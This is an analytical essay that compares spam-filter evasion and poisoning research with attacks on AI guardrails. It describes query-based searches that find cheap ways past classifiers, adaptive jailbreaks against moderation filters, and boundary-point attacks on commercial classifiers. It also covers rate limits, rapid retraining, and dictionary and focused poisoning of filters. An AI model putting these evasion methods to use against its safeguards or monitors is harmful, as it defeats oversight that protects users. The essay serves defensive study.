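They describe a message x by its features, where xᵢ is 1 if word i appears and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier c gives 1 to messages it blocks and 0 to messages it passes. The attacker has an ideal message, xᵃ, which is the advert they would send if there were no filter. Every change makes the advert a little worse, and in the simplest version all changes are equally costly:

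$$a(x) = \sum_i |x_i - x_i^a|$$

This just counts the words the attacker has added or removed. A more realistic version gives each word its own cost, since removing the product's name does more damage to an advert than removing "very". The best the attacker can do is the cheapest message that passes:

$$\text{MAC}(c,a) = \min_{x:\,c(x)=0} a(x)$$

Lowd and Meek call a type of classifier "learnable" if an attacker can always find a message that passes at the minimal adversarial cost (MAC) using a reasonable number of queries. The attacker starts with one message that passes and one that doesn't, and can test any others. The number of queries is reasonable if it grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as the number of features. If the attacker can only guarantee a cost of at most k times the MAC, the classifier is "k-learnable".

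An attacker can evade a filter without reconstructing all of it. For a linear filter with yes-or-no features, Lowd and Meek proved that even working out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. But they also proved that these filters are 2-learnable when all changes count equally. This means an attacker can always find a disguise that needs at most twice as many changes as the best one, even if much of the filter remains unknown to them.

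The attacker starts from the message that passes and lists every way it differs from the ideal advert. They undo any change the message doesn't need in order to pass, then look for two changes they can replace with a single new one, and repeat until neither step works. The final message has at most twice as many changes as necessary. Suppose some other passing message had fewer than half as many. Its most helpful change would have to do more than the two least helpful changes in the current message combined, so the attacker could have made that swap and the search would not have stopped.

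When features can take any value, not just yes or no, the attacker can get as close to the minimum sacrifice as they like. They only need to change one feature, the one that moves the score furthest for the sacrifice involved.

Lowd and Meek tested the yes-or-no method on the Hotmail filters, with 1,000 runs for each filter and word list. In more than half of the runs, the disguise needed at most 17% more word changes than the best possible one, and it never needed more than 50% more. With the full dictionary, the median run took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against logistic regression. With 1,000 words chosen at random, the medians fell to 23,000 and 9,000, and the disguises were only slightly longer, so an attacker doesn't need to know much about which words to try. These figures leave out the 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against logistic regression that never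 found a pair of messages to start from. Most of those runs failed because the attacker could change only the words in the body of the email.

Some classifiers are much harder to beat. If a classifier passed only two messages, an attacker who knew one could find the other only by luck or by trying an astronomical number of possibilities. Such a classifier would be useless as a spam filter, but it shows that the guarantee depends on the type of classifier.

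The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can set each feature directly, which Lowd and Meek called an idealisation. The assumption roughly holds for words in an email but not for the activations that Anthropic's probe uses, so the proofs don't settle whether such a probe is easy or hard to beat. Lowd and Meek hoped that later work would find classifiers that are provably difficult to reverse engineer, and a guardrail doesn't meet that standard just because nobody has beaten it yet.

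### Cutting off the feedback

All of these attacks stop working if the spammer can't find out what happened to the test messages. John Graham-Cumming, who worked on the open-source filter POPFile, tested this in 2004. He first added random words to a short spam message without any feedback, and only 0.04% of the modified messages got through (Graham-Cumming, 2006, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*).

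Graham-Cumming then added a tracking image to the spam. The recipient's email program downloads this picture from the sender's server when it displays the message, so the sender can tell that the message arrived. For each message that arrived, he used its random words to train a second Bayesian filter, which gradually learned which words helped spam pass the first one. After sending 10,000 spam messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam through.

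Graham-Cumming considered the attack impractical, and email programs could easily stop it by not loading remote images automatically. Spammers can also learn from bounce messages and the receiving server's error codes, so he recommended cutting those off too. He wrote that an active attack is trivial to defeat when the attacker gets no feedback.

That is true for a filter like POPFile, which learns from one person's mail and runs where the spammer can't see the results, but it is much less true for webmail. A spammer with an account at the same provider can check their own inbox instead of relying on a tracking image. The provider can't hide the verdict from the spammer without also hiding it from its customers.

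### Adding noise to the verdicts

A filter that can't hide its verdicts could make them less reliable by sometimes giving the wrong answer on purpose. This would defeat First-N and Best-N as written, because a single false answer can put a useless word on the attacker's list. Lowd and Meek doubted that this would work for long, since an attacker can send each test several times and go with the majority.

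If the filter reversed its verdict on a random 10% of messages, an attacker could send each test five times and the majority verdict would be wrong less than 1% of the time. First-N would then need about 15,000 queries against naive Bayes instead of 3,000, which is still few for someone who wants to reach 10 million inboxes. The noise would hinder the attacker only during testing, while the filter would keep discarding up to a tenth of everyone's legitimate mail every day.

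A more careful version would add noise only to the verdicts on messages close to the threshold, leaving clear cases unaffected. But an attacker who saw inconsistent verdicts could then infer that a message was close to the threshold, which is exactly what the attacker is trying to find out in the first step of the attack. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and Lowd and Meek listed the effect of noise as an open question. The basic problem is hard to avoid, though, because a filter's verdicts have to be mostly right to be useful.

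### Can a guardrail hide its verdict?

A guardrail's verdicts are even harder to hide from a jailbreaker than a webmail filter's are from a spammer. A refusal reveals the verdict, and so does a fallback to a weaker model if the user is told about it. For example, when a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8.

The only way to conceal the verdict is to secretly give a worse answer. Anthropic tried this in June 2026. Fable 5's system card disclosed a safeguard against people using the model to develop competing frontier models, for instance by building the infrastructure to train them. When the safeguard detected such a request, it would make Fable less effective at the task without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

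Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the complaints began within hours of the release and came from both open-source researchers who often criticise Anthropic and AI safety experts who usually agree with it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

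*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". The company said that making them robust takes time, whereas invisible safeguards can cover a narrower range of requests, so it could release the model quickly with very few false positives. It now called this the wrong tradeoff. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology, and a spokesperson told Goldman that work on the classifiers might lead to more false positives for users.

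This suggests that if attackers can see exactly where the filter's boundary is, a developer needs to set it further from the dangerous requests, which blocks more harmless ones.

Anthropic withdrew the silent version too quickly for anyone to find out whether it would have stopped attackers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a forum post from the day after the release, makes the best case that it would have. Automated attacks need a clear signal of success or failure, and it is much harder to tell whether an answer is slightly worse than it should be. One commenter replied that a well-resourced government would work out the pattern in a few hours. Another doubted this, since someone who has never seen Fable's best work on a problem has nothing to compare the weakened version with.

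The drawbacks were much clearer. The post's writer talked to researchers, and hardly any of them could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, so they were reluctant to use Fable at all. A measure aimed at 0.03% of traffic had made many other people distrust Fable's answers. Users also couldn't report the safeguard's mistakes. After the reversal, one commenter said that Fable had switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, and that the answer was good enough that they wouldn't have noticed without the message. Anthropic can only learn about this kind of false positive if users know it has happened.

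Another question in the post is why, if silence works so well, Anthropic didn't use it for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a successful jailbreak would presumably do more harm. Anthropic's statement suggests that speed was the main reason for its choice, so it may not have considered silence the stronger defence.

Keeping the filter's verdicts secret is more promising against prompt injection. Someone who hides instructions in a web page doesn't normally see the conversation in which an assistant reads it, so the assistant can warn its user without alerting the attacker. But the attacker may be able to open an account with the same assistant and test the page there, as spammers did with webmail.

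### Why fixed and adaptive tests disagree

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026) reported that an automated search had beaten classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI using only whether each request was flagged. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) had already reported that attackers could beat 12 published defences by adapting to each one.

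In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, first released in December 2025, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten known jailbreak methods on seven language models, using 417 harmful requests. They ran the prompts and the models' replies through six filters. At least one filter caught nearly every attack, including methods that succeeded more than 90% of the time against some models without a filter.

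"At least one filter" is a generous standard, because a filter that blocks everything would meet it. One of the six, Meta's original PromptGuard, came close to blocking everything, and it flagged every harmless prompt in a separate test. However, the result doesn't depend on PromptGuard. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, let through at most 9% of the attack prompts for any combination of jailbreak and model. It wrongly flagged 14% of a set of deliberately difficult harmless prompts, such as a request for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology.

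The more important limitation is that the attacks were fixed. Their inventors had designed them to get around a model's safety training, and mostly hadn't considered a separate filter. Xin and colleagues therefore ran a small additional test in which one automated attack took the filter into account. In the standard version, the attack stopped as soon as the model gave a harmful answer. In the adaptive version, it carried on until the answer also got past OpenAI's moderation filter. The results were very different:

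| Test | Attacks that succeeded | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack, with filter | 28.4% | 2.03 |
| Adaptive attack, with filter | 88.3% | 3.42 |
| Attack with no filter | 97.6% | not given |

The same filter stopped most attacks in one test and few in the other. Xin and colleagues correctly conclude that filters still make jailbreaking take more effort, but here the filter added less than one and a half rounds on average. The moderation filter wasn't the best of the six and missed 23% of even undisguised harmful requests, so a stronger one might have stopped more attacks.

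A fixed test measures how well a filter recognises existing attacks, while an adaptive test measures how well it holds up against an attacker who can keep trying. Lowd and Meek's spam results show the same difference. Attackers had to add 149 words to get spam past a logistic regression filter by guessing, but only 9 after testing the filter.

Repetition alone explains a lot of the difference. If each attempt has a probability p of getting through, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

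$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a filter catches 95% of attacks, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one past it. Real attempts aren't independent. The filter may catch all 50 if they are similar, but an attacker who learns from each failure can have a better than 92% chance.

Fixed tests are still useful, because many attackers don't adapt much. The hackers in the Cisco Talos logs mostly claimed to have permission. Against people like this, who use ordinary wording or copy a jailbreak from the internet, a classifier's score on known attacks is a reasonable guide to how well it will work. But the score is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do, and one skilled attacker can publish a jailbreak for everyone else to copy. Anthropic accounts for this in its draft scale of jailbreak severity, which rates techniques as more severe if they are easy to obtain.

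### Catching the person who is probing

The formula also suggests limiting n, the number of attempts, as a defence. Suppose a guardrail catches 99.9% of attempts. An attacker who makes 10,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once, but one who loses their account after 10 has only about a 1% chance. Combining a good classifier with quick bans works much better than using either alone.

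Probing is also easy to notice, at least in principle. Davies and colleagues' searches took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifier and 800,000 against OpenAI's, and drew a very large number of flags. The queries cost only a few hundred dollars, so price alone wouldn't deter a serious attacker. But the accounts were exempt from bans, and the researchers note that repeated flags would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned. Their experiment therefore shows that the classifiers could be beaten from exempt accounts, but leaves open whether the attack would have worked from an ordinary one.

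The UK AI Security Institute, where most of the team works, also says that defences which look at one interaction at a time will struggle against this kind of attack. It recommends monitoring traffic for suspicious patterns across interactions. Email providers could have looked for First-N attacks in a similar way, because a First-N attacker sends a long series of messages that differ by one word, which no normal correspondent does.

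Anthropic's later review of logs is a layer of this kind. The best evidence that OpenAI has one is Davies and colleagues' remark about likely bans. Anthropic's public descriptions of the Fable 5 safeguards don't include the number of flags that leads to a ban. If they did, attackers would know how many tests they could safely run.

That number is hard to choose. Anthropic's 2026 classifier design would have refused about one query in 2,000 on live traffic, so someone who sends 100 queries a day would see a refusal roughly every three weeks if refusals fell evenly on all users. But a security researcher or a biologist may set off a classifier repeatedly during normal work, so ten refusals in one afternoon are less suspicious than that average rate would suggest. The larger safety margin on Fable 5 makes this worse, and Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier it added in June flags harmless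 requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Banning people just for having many flags would therefore remove some of the most valuable legitimate users. It would be safer to look for signs of an automated search, such as thousands of very similar requests in a short time.

A simple rule would also catch researchers who look for jailbreaks in good faith. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where these researchers can submit jailbreaks they find in Fable 5.

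Attackers can also replace banned accounts. If a company banned each account after 100 flags, a search that drew 500,000 flags would use up 5,000 accounts. Getting that many is hard if each one needs a verified identity or a new payment card, but much easier if accounts are free, as they were at Hotmail. A company can make the search harder still if it can link accounts run by the same person.

None of this works for a guardrail that anyone can download. An attacker can run a private copy of LlamaGuard, for example, and test it as often as they like without anyone else seeing the flags. A company that relies on an unmodified open guardrail may see only the finished attack.

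## Retraining as the main defence, and how fast each side moves

Banning suspicious accounts slows attackers down, but some will still find words that get spam past the filter. Lowd and Meek therefore looked for a defence against spammers who already have a list of such words. They considered detecting the lists, since a string of unrelated words looks odd, but a spammer could instead copy ordinary paragraphs from the internet that happen to contain many of these words. The only defence they found effective was to retrain the filter often on recent mail.

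Retraining works because good words become less useful to spammers as they use them. Suppose "meeting" appears in 10% of legitimate messages and 2% of spam. Naive Bayes gives it a weight of log(0.02/0.10), or −1.61. If spammers add the word until it appears in 10% of spam, its weight after retraining is zero, and adding it achieves nothing. If it appears in 30% of spam, its weight is +1.10 and it counts against them, as random dictionary words already did by 2004. The word also stops helping legitimate senders, and an attacker can cause this on purpose.

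### One round of retraining

To test this, Lowd and Meek split 10,000 Hotmail messages from the first week of May 2004 evenly between retraining and testing. They disguised the spam with words from a list of 1,000 that First-N or Best-N had found, adding one word at a time until the message passed. If 100 words weren't enough, they left the message as it was. They then added several copies of the retraining half to the original 500,000 training messages, so that the 5,000 new messages would carry enough weight.

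The table shows how much less spam each filter blocked under attack, compared with the original filter when nobody was attacking it:

| Filter and attack | Fall in blocked spam before retraining | Fall after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, First-N | 62.5% | −0.02% |
| Naive Bayes, Best-N | 87.2% | −1.4% |
| Logistic regression, First-N | 99.8% | −0.3% |
| Logistic regression, Best-N | 99.9% | 0.15% |

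A negative number means the retrained filter blocked slightly more spam than the original. Logistic regression lost almost all its ability to block spam under the attacks but recovered just as well as naive Bayes after retraining, so it depends more on frequent retraining.

These results are a bit optimistic. Lowd and Meek chose the number of copies that worked best on the test messages. More importantly, the disguised spam in both halves used words from the same list. The experiment shows that a filter can unlearn a list once it has labelled examples, but the spammer never got to probe the retrained filter for new words. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can be retrained faster than spammers can find new lists.

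Their own figures give some reason to doubt it. In more than 60% of runs, First-N found 100 good words in under 1,000 queries. A spammer sending one test message every ten seconds would finish in less than three hours, and could go faster by testing many words at once. A filter retrained once a day could be out of date for most of the day.

Bhuthegowda's thesis *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam* (2018), which Lowd supervised, simulated a longer contest over ten batches of mail. The filter trained on the first batch. A spammer who knew all the filter's weights then disguised the next batch, with a fixed limit on changes, and the filter retrained before the next round. When the spammer added good words, filters that kept all their earlier training data did well, whether or not they had trained on disguised spam, but filters that trained only on the latest batch did badly.

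But when the spammer removed incriminating words instead, the best filter was the one that had trained on every disguised batch so far. A filter that kept all its data but never trained on disguised spam got steadily worse. The simulation assigned random costs to the spammer's changes, and all of its legitimate mail came from one company, Enron, so the exact accuracy figures don't mean much. Still, the comparison suggests that a defender should collect examples of new attacks and keep the old ones.

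### How long spam tricks lasted

Real spammers abandoned tricks, sometimes quickly. At Hotmail, they adapted to some new filtering techniques within a week of deployment. *Novelty, Trends and Questions* (Graham-Cumming, 2004) examined 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos had collected between July 2003 and April 2004. One popular trick was to break up words like "Viagra" with HTML comments, which a filter reads but an email program doesn't display. Its use declined over the ten months. Hiding good words in white text on a white background remained popular throughout.

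About 80% of the messages still used a trick, but the share with none was growing. Graham-Cumming thought some spammers had realised their disguises made spam easier to spot, since legitimate email hardly ever has a comment in the middle of a word. He advised customers to insist on a filter that updated at least daily.

Other spammers were using more tricks to evade filters. According to conference notes published by Apache (2004), the software foundation behind SpamAssassin, Geoff Hulten of Microsoft compared two samples of Hotmail spam from about a year apart. The average number of tricks per message rose from 1.33 in 2003 to 1.73 in 2004. The share of spam with added links to respectable websites, a good-word attack using web addresses, rose from zero to 10%.

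Pu and Webb made the best-known attempt to count which tricks survived, in 2006. They ran SpamAssassin's tests on several years of spam and tracked how often each test matched. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the study on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007 and set out both sets of results:

| What happened to the trait that each test detects | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
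|---|---|---|
| It died out or nearly did | 48% | 51% |
| It persisted | 13% | 31% |
| It fluctuated or followed a mixed pattern | 39% | 18% |

The agreement on the first row is less impressive than it looks, because Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact definitions and Irwin and Friedman wrote their own. Irwin and Friedman's "extinct" group also includes traits that were hardly ever present. Still, both studies found that a large share of the traits never went away.

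Neither count shows whether filters caused the extinctions. Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues looked into this in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* by running six releases of SpamAssassin, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The January 2007 release would have been the best of the six for more than 65% of spam sent in 2006, but for less than 30% of spam sent in 2007. SpamAssassin's developers were also changing their rules quickly. Between October 2002 and July 2003, they dropped 347 of 655 rules and added 283.

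Most tricks became rarer after a release of the filter that detected them. Invalid message IDs in the style of Microsoft Outlook, for instance, fell from 23% of spam to 1%, and subject lines in capitals fell from 13% to 1%. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because developers write rules for tricks that are common at the time, and a trick at its peak can only become less common. But the timing fits the idea that spammers were reacting to the filter.

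Some traits, however, became more common in spam after SpamAssassin began to detect them. Illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% of spam to 5%. Calais Guerra and colleagues list ten such traits, five of which concern how the sending computer identified itself to the receiving server. Those five came from the machines and software that sent the mail, and may have been harder for a spammer to change than the wording.

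Old tricks also survived because some of the many spammers used outdated software. For about 40% of the spam sent in 2010, an older release of the filter matched more rules than the newest one. Calais Guerra and colleagues warn that a filter that follows only the latest trends may let old spam back in, and they suggest combining old filters with new ones. Bhuthegowda's simulation supports the same conclusion.

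### Retraining a guardrail from one example

Lowd and Meek retrained their filters on thousands of messages, but a guardrail's developer may have only one example of a new jailbreak. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed using a language model to generate more. Attackers had publicly broken even the best defences within hours of release, so the team suggested that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block them quickly instead of trying to build a defence that never fails.

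Peng and colleagues' method starts with one successful jailbreak. A language model summarises the strategy behind it and writes up to 1,000 variations aimed at different harmful requests. The developer then retrains the guardrail classifier on these variations and on ordinary harmless queries. They tested the method with six types of jailbreak on GPT-4o and two small open models, all now long out of date, using an early version of LlamaGuard as the classifier.

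After a single example of each type, further attacks of the same types succeeded 99.6% less often. The team also tested a modified version of each attack, to imitate a jailbreaker who adapts an old technique, and these succeeded 93.6% less often. When retraining left out the variations, attacks across both sets still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when it included all of them.

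Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns to match the jailbreaks, much like SpamAssassin's rules for misspellings of Viagra. The patterns worked well on the original attacks but much less well on the modified ones. A retrained classifier, by contrast, had learned more than the exact wording of the attacks.

The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless queries than before. However, the test queries came from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations after the team had filtered out inappropriate content, and the harmless training examples came from the same collection. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier treats harmless requests that look suspicious, which are the ones a stricter classifier is most likely to block.

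As in Lowd and Meek's experiment, the attackers didn't get a chance to respond to the new classifier. The researchers wrote the modified attacks without seeing how it behaved. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew about the method might design jailbreaks to exploit it.

Many guardrails still aren't retrained on new attacks. *DARWIN* (2026), a paper on jailbreak testing, notes that LlamaGuard, Qwen3Guard and other well-known open classifiers are trained on a fixed dataset and don't change after release.

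*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that keeps learning. It reached its best detection rate on a new type of jailbreak after a median of two small updates, although the hardest type took 38. Updating is therefore quick, and a developer may spend much longer waiting for the first example of a new type.

### The June 2026 repair

Anthropic repaired a commercial guardrail in a few weeks. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by 30 June it had trained a new classifier against a bypass that Amazon's researchers had reported. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic didn't state in its announcement how well the classifier blocks variations. Peng and colleagues measured variations separately and found them harder to stop.

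The new classifier raises extra false alarms on coding requests, a side effect that barely showed up in the Rapid Response tests. Anthropic doesn't say how many. They probably arise from the behaviour the classifier had to block. The bypass got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic describes as routine defensive work that several weaker models could also do. As with claims of permission, the same request can come from an attacker or from the program's owner.

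This race was also easier than most because a government order kept Fable 5 offline for most of the period, so nobody could use the bypass on it or test the new classifier while Anthropic was working. Anthropic now plans to start deploying temporary measures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

There is some evidence that old jailbreaks work less well on newer models. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, tries its whole catalogue on each new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN finished testing. 0DIN also sells a tool for scanning models against known attacks, so it has an interest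 in showing that some still work.

The fall from 91 to 11 suggests real progress, but retraining may not be the main cause. Fable 5 launched with a much larger safety margin than earlier models, which would stop many old jailbreaks even if no classifier had been trained on them. The counts also come from a fixed test that covers only techniques 0DIN already had.

### When there is nothing to retrain on

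Spam filters had a large supply of fresh examples. Hotmail's volunteers classified tens of thousands of messages by hand every day, according to notes published by Apache. Sophos collected about 90,000 spam messages a day from trap addresses. Nobody had a legitimate reason to write to these addresses, so whatever arrived was spam and needed no labelling.

Spammers couldn't avoid supplying this evidence, because they only made money by sending a lot of mail. If one recipient in 10,000 reports a message that reaches 10 million inboxes, the provider gets 1,000 labelled examples. A jailbreaker, however, may need only a few answers. Suppose that a review of the logs catches 5% of successful jailbreaks, after the attacker already has the answers. The developer then has a 64% chance of catching a technique that is used 20 times, but only about a 10% chance of catching one that is used twice.

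This is why Peng and colleagues say rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm, or where an attacker needs a long series of answers. It also works better if people try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting a model to swear, before they use it for something dangerous.

Jailbreaks that circulate online are much more like spam. Thousands of people may copy the same prompt, and the developer can copy it too. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that automates the collection by searching for newly published jailbreak datasets and research papers. It chooses datasets partly by their popularity, so it will tend to learn well-known attacks, and it can't learn a technique that its inventor has kept secret.

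Defenders with enough live traffic can learn about some unpublished attacks from it, but only if they notice when their guardrail fails. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a small guardrail through six rounds of retraining, each of which began when the system confirmed a failure in the conversations it was screening. The threats it found included three new jailbreak techniques and three kinds of harmful content that the guardrail hadn't covered.

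Defenders can also attack their own classifiers. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a summary of a conference talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju, says real attacks on a guardrail arrive "rarely and unpredictably". Bolloju's team therefore uses AI agents to invent attacks and try them on the live classifier. The attacks that get through become training data, along with legitimate prompts the classifier wrongly blocked. A new version goes into use only if it still catches enough attacks and its false positives stay within a set limit.

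Synthetic attacks are cheap, and a defender can run millions of them without risking a ban. They are probably best at covering variations on known techniques, as they did in Rapid Response. It is harder to know whether they cover what a skilled attacker will think of next. Even if an agent finds no new weaknesses, attackers may still find some. The agents can also produce more findings than people can check, and Bolloju's summary mentions sorting out the false positives as a separate problem.

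Bug bounties bring in ideas from outside. Researchers revealed the bypass that Anthropic fixed in June, and the company's HackerOne programme may bring in more such reports. 0DIN says its community includes tens of thousands of researchers. Bounties help most when honest researchers and criminals tend to discover the same techniques, because fixing what the researchers report then also stops the criminals. A criminal group or government that finds an unusual technique has little reason to sell it to the developer, and can keep using it until someone else discovers it or a review of the logs reveals it.

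## Poisoning the feedback loop

Spam traps, user reports and bug bounties all supply a classifier with new examples from outside, and attackers can supply examples too. Poisoning means corrupting a filter's training data, either so that it misses the attacker's spam or so that it blocks so much legitimate mail that users switch it off and all the spam gets through.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) added a narrower version of the second aim. For example, a company competing for a contract might want its rivals' bids to land in the customer's spam folder while the customer's other mail arrives as usual.

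### Ruining a filter with a dictionary

Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, the open-source filter with the "unsure" folder, which people had downloaded over 700,000 times. SpamBayes gives each word w a spam score:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(w) + h(w)}$$

Here s(w) is the share of spam emails in the training data that contain the word, and h(w) is the share of legitimate emails that do. Scores run from near 0 for words typical of legitimate email to near 1 for words typical of spam. If the filter has seen a word only a few times, it moves the word's score towards a neutral value. It then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into a score for the whole message. By default, it delivers messages that score 0.15 or less, treats those above 0.9 as spam, and marks the rest as unsure.

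The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words. These emails are correctly labelled as spam in the training data, so the filter learns to treat ordinary words as a sign of spam. The attack works without forged labels or a break-in, as long as the filter's owner retrains on incoming mail. Nelson and colleagues assumed an organisation would do this regularly, perhaps every week.

For example, suppose the training data contains 5,000 legitimate emails and 5,000 spam emails, and "quarterly" appears in 20 of the legitimate ones and one of the spam ones. Its score is about 0.05. If the attacker sends 101 emails containing the word, it appears in 102 of 5,101 spam emails, and its score rises to 0.83. A more common word, found in 500 legitimate emails and 25 spam ones, would rise only from 0.05 to 0.20. The attack therefore raises the scores of fairly rare words the most, and a dictionary contains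 many of them.

Adding a word to the attack email doesn't weaken the email's effect on how the filter scores the other words. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include as many words as possible, which Nelson and colleagues call a dictionary attack. They tried it with an English dictionary of 98,568 words and with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet list worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 of these emails in a training set of about 10,000, SpamBayes misfiled 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues concluded that at that error rate most users would be better off without the filter.

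The 101 attack emails made up only 1% of the messages, but they would have contained roughly three times as many words as all the original training mail, since Nelson and colleagues report that 204 of the Usenet emails contained about 6.4 times as many. An email with 90,000 different words is also easy to notice, and a provider could refuse to train on anything that long. Nelson and colleagues thought attackers could adapt to such checks, but didn't test this.

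### Hiding one email

An attacker who can guess what a particular email will say needs far fewer words to get it blocked. Nelson and colleagues call this a focused attack. For example, a dishonest contractor sends a customer spam that mentions rival companies, their products and their employees. Once the filter retrains on these messages, the rivals' bids look like spam to it.

Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 legitimate emails chosen at random, using a mailbox of 5,000 messages and 300 attack emails. When the attacker correctly guessed 30% of the words in the target, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time, although that figure is approximate because there were only 20 targets. The attack was much weaker with fewer emails. When the attacker sent 100 attack emails and correctly guessed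 half the words, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

A focused attack is also much harder to notice than a dictionary attack, which makes the filter fail on all kinds of mail, so users complain. After a focused attack, most mail arrives normally, and the customer may never find out that another company submitted a bid.

### Two defences for SpamBayes

Nelson and colleagues' first defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures the harm each new email would do before the filter learns from it. RONI trains a small filter on 20 emails, trains another on the same 20 plus the new one, and compares how well the two sort 50 test emails. It repeats this five times with different samples and discards the new email if adding it makes the results much worse. One email strongly influences a filter trained on only 20 others, so the damage is easy to measure.

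Every dictionary email reduced the number of correctly delivered legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. With a cutoff between those numbers, RONI caught all the dictionary emails without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. But it couldn't distinguish focused attacks from ordinary spam, because a focused attack damages the score of an email that hasn't arrived yet, and the test sample contains only old mail.

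The other defence adjusts the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so a higher cutoff might still separate them. The filter trains on half of the data and uses the other half to choose new thresholds. In a preliminary experiment, this kept all legitimate mail out of the spam folder, though a moderate amount still went into "unsure". Almost all the spam went into "unsure" too, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the mailbox, so users would have had to sort it by hand.

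### Was poisoning ever practical?

Two years earlier, Graham-Cumming had reviewed the published attacks and concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". He noticed that companies' opinions depended on what they sold. Two vendors of non-Bayesian filters said poisoning worked against Bayesian filters, while a company that sold a Bayesian filter said it had little effect.

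A 2004 technical report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd provides evidence of over-blocking. They added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. They suggested that filters should ignore common words, which any attacker can guess.

Graham-Cumming also tried a new attack of his own to get spam delivered. He sent a filter a flood of messages that each contained one random eight-letter string, such as HLAHEJGE. The filter classified these as spam and then trained on its own classifications, so each message made the real spam words look rarer. If 340 out of 3,400 spam messages contain "mortgage", the word appears in 10% of spam. After another 340,000 messages without it, it appears in only 0.1%, which makes it a much weaker sign of spam.

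The attack worked, but it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages through, about 3,400 for each one delivered. It also made the filter slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. A filter could defeat the attack by deleting words it had rarely seen, or by not training automatically on its own classifications.

Five months later, *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) described an attack that took much less effort. POPFile counted every repetition of a word, so a spammer could choose a common word that was very slightly more typical of legitimate mail than of spam and repeat it 1,000 times. For one user, each occurrence of "one" multiplied the odds that a message was legitimate by about 1.15, so a thousand repetitions outweighed anything else in the message. For long-time users, between 50% and 80% of the most common English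 words were more typical of legitimate mail, so a spammer could pick one without knowing the recipient.

The poisoning happens when the user corrects the mistake, which is what the filter's designers wanted the user to do. Marking the message as spam adds 1,000 to the spam count for "one", and later messages that contain the word look suspicious. To show this, Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three spam messages that repeated "thanks", "next" and "end", and then corrected POPFile's classification of each. POPFile then classified a friendly note about a mail archive as spam. They had chosen the words to match that note, but a spammer who sent hundreds of messages might use the same words by chance. Capping the number of times a word counts in one message would stop the attack, and SpamBayes was never vulnerable to it because it counts each word only once per message.

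Most of this supports Graham-Cumming's verdict. Even the dictionary attack, which needed only 101 emails, failed against RONI. The focused attack is the exception, because 300 emails is a practical number and Nelson and colleagues had no working defence. The attacker must care about one recipient and know roughly what someone else will write to that person. A dishonest contractor might meet both conditions, but someone selling pills to millions of strangers doesn't.

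### Votes from stolen accounts

Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker's emails would always enter the training data as spam. They noted that an attacker who could get emails labelled as legitimate would be more powerful, and webmail made this possible.

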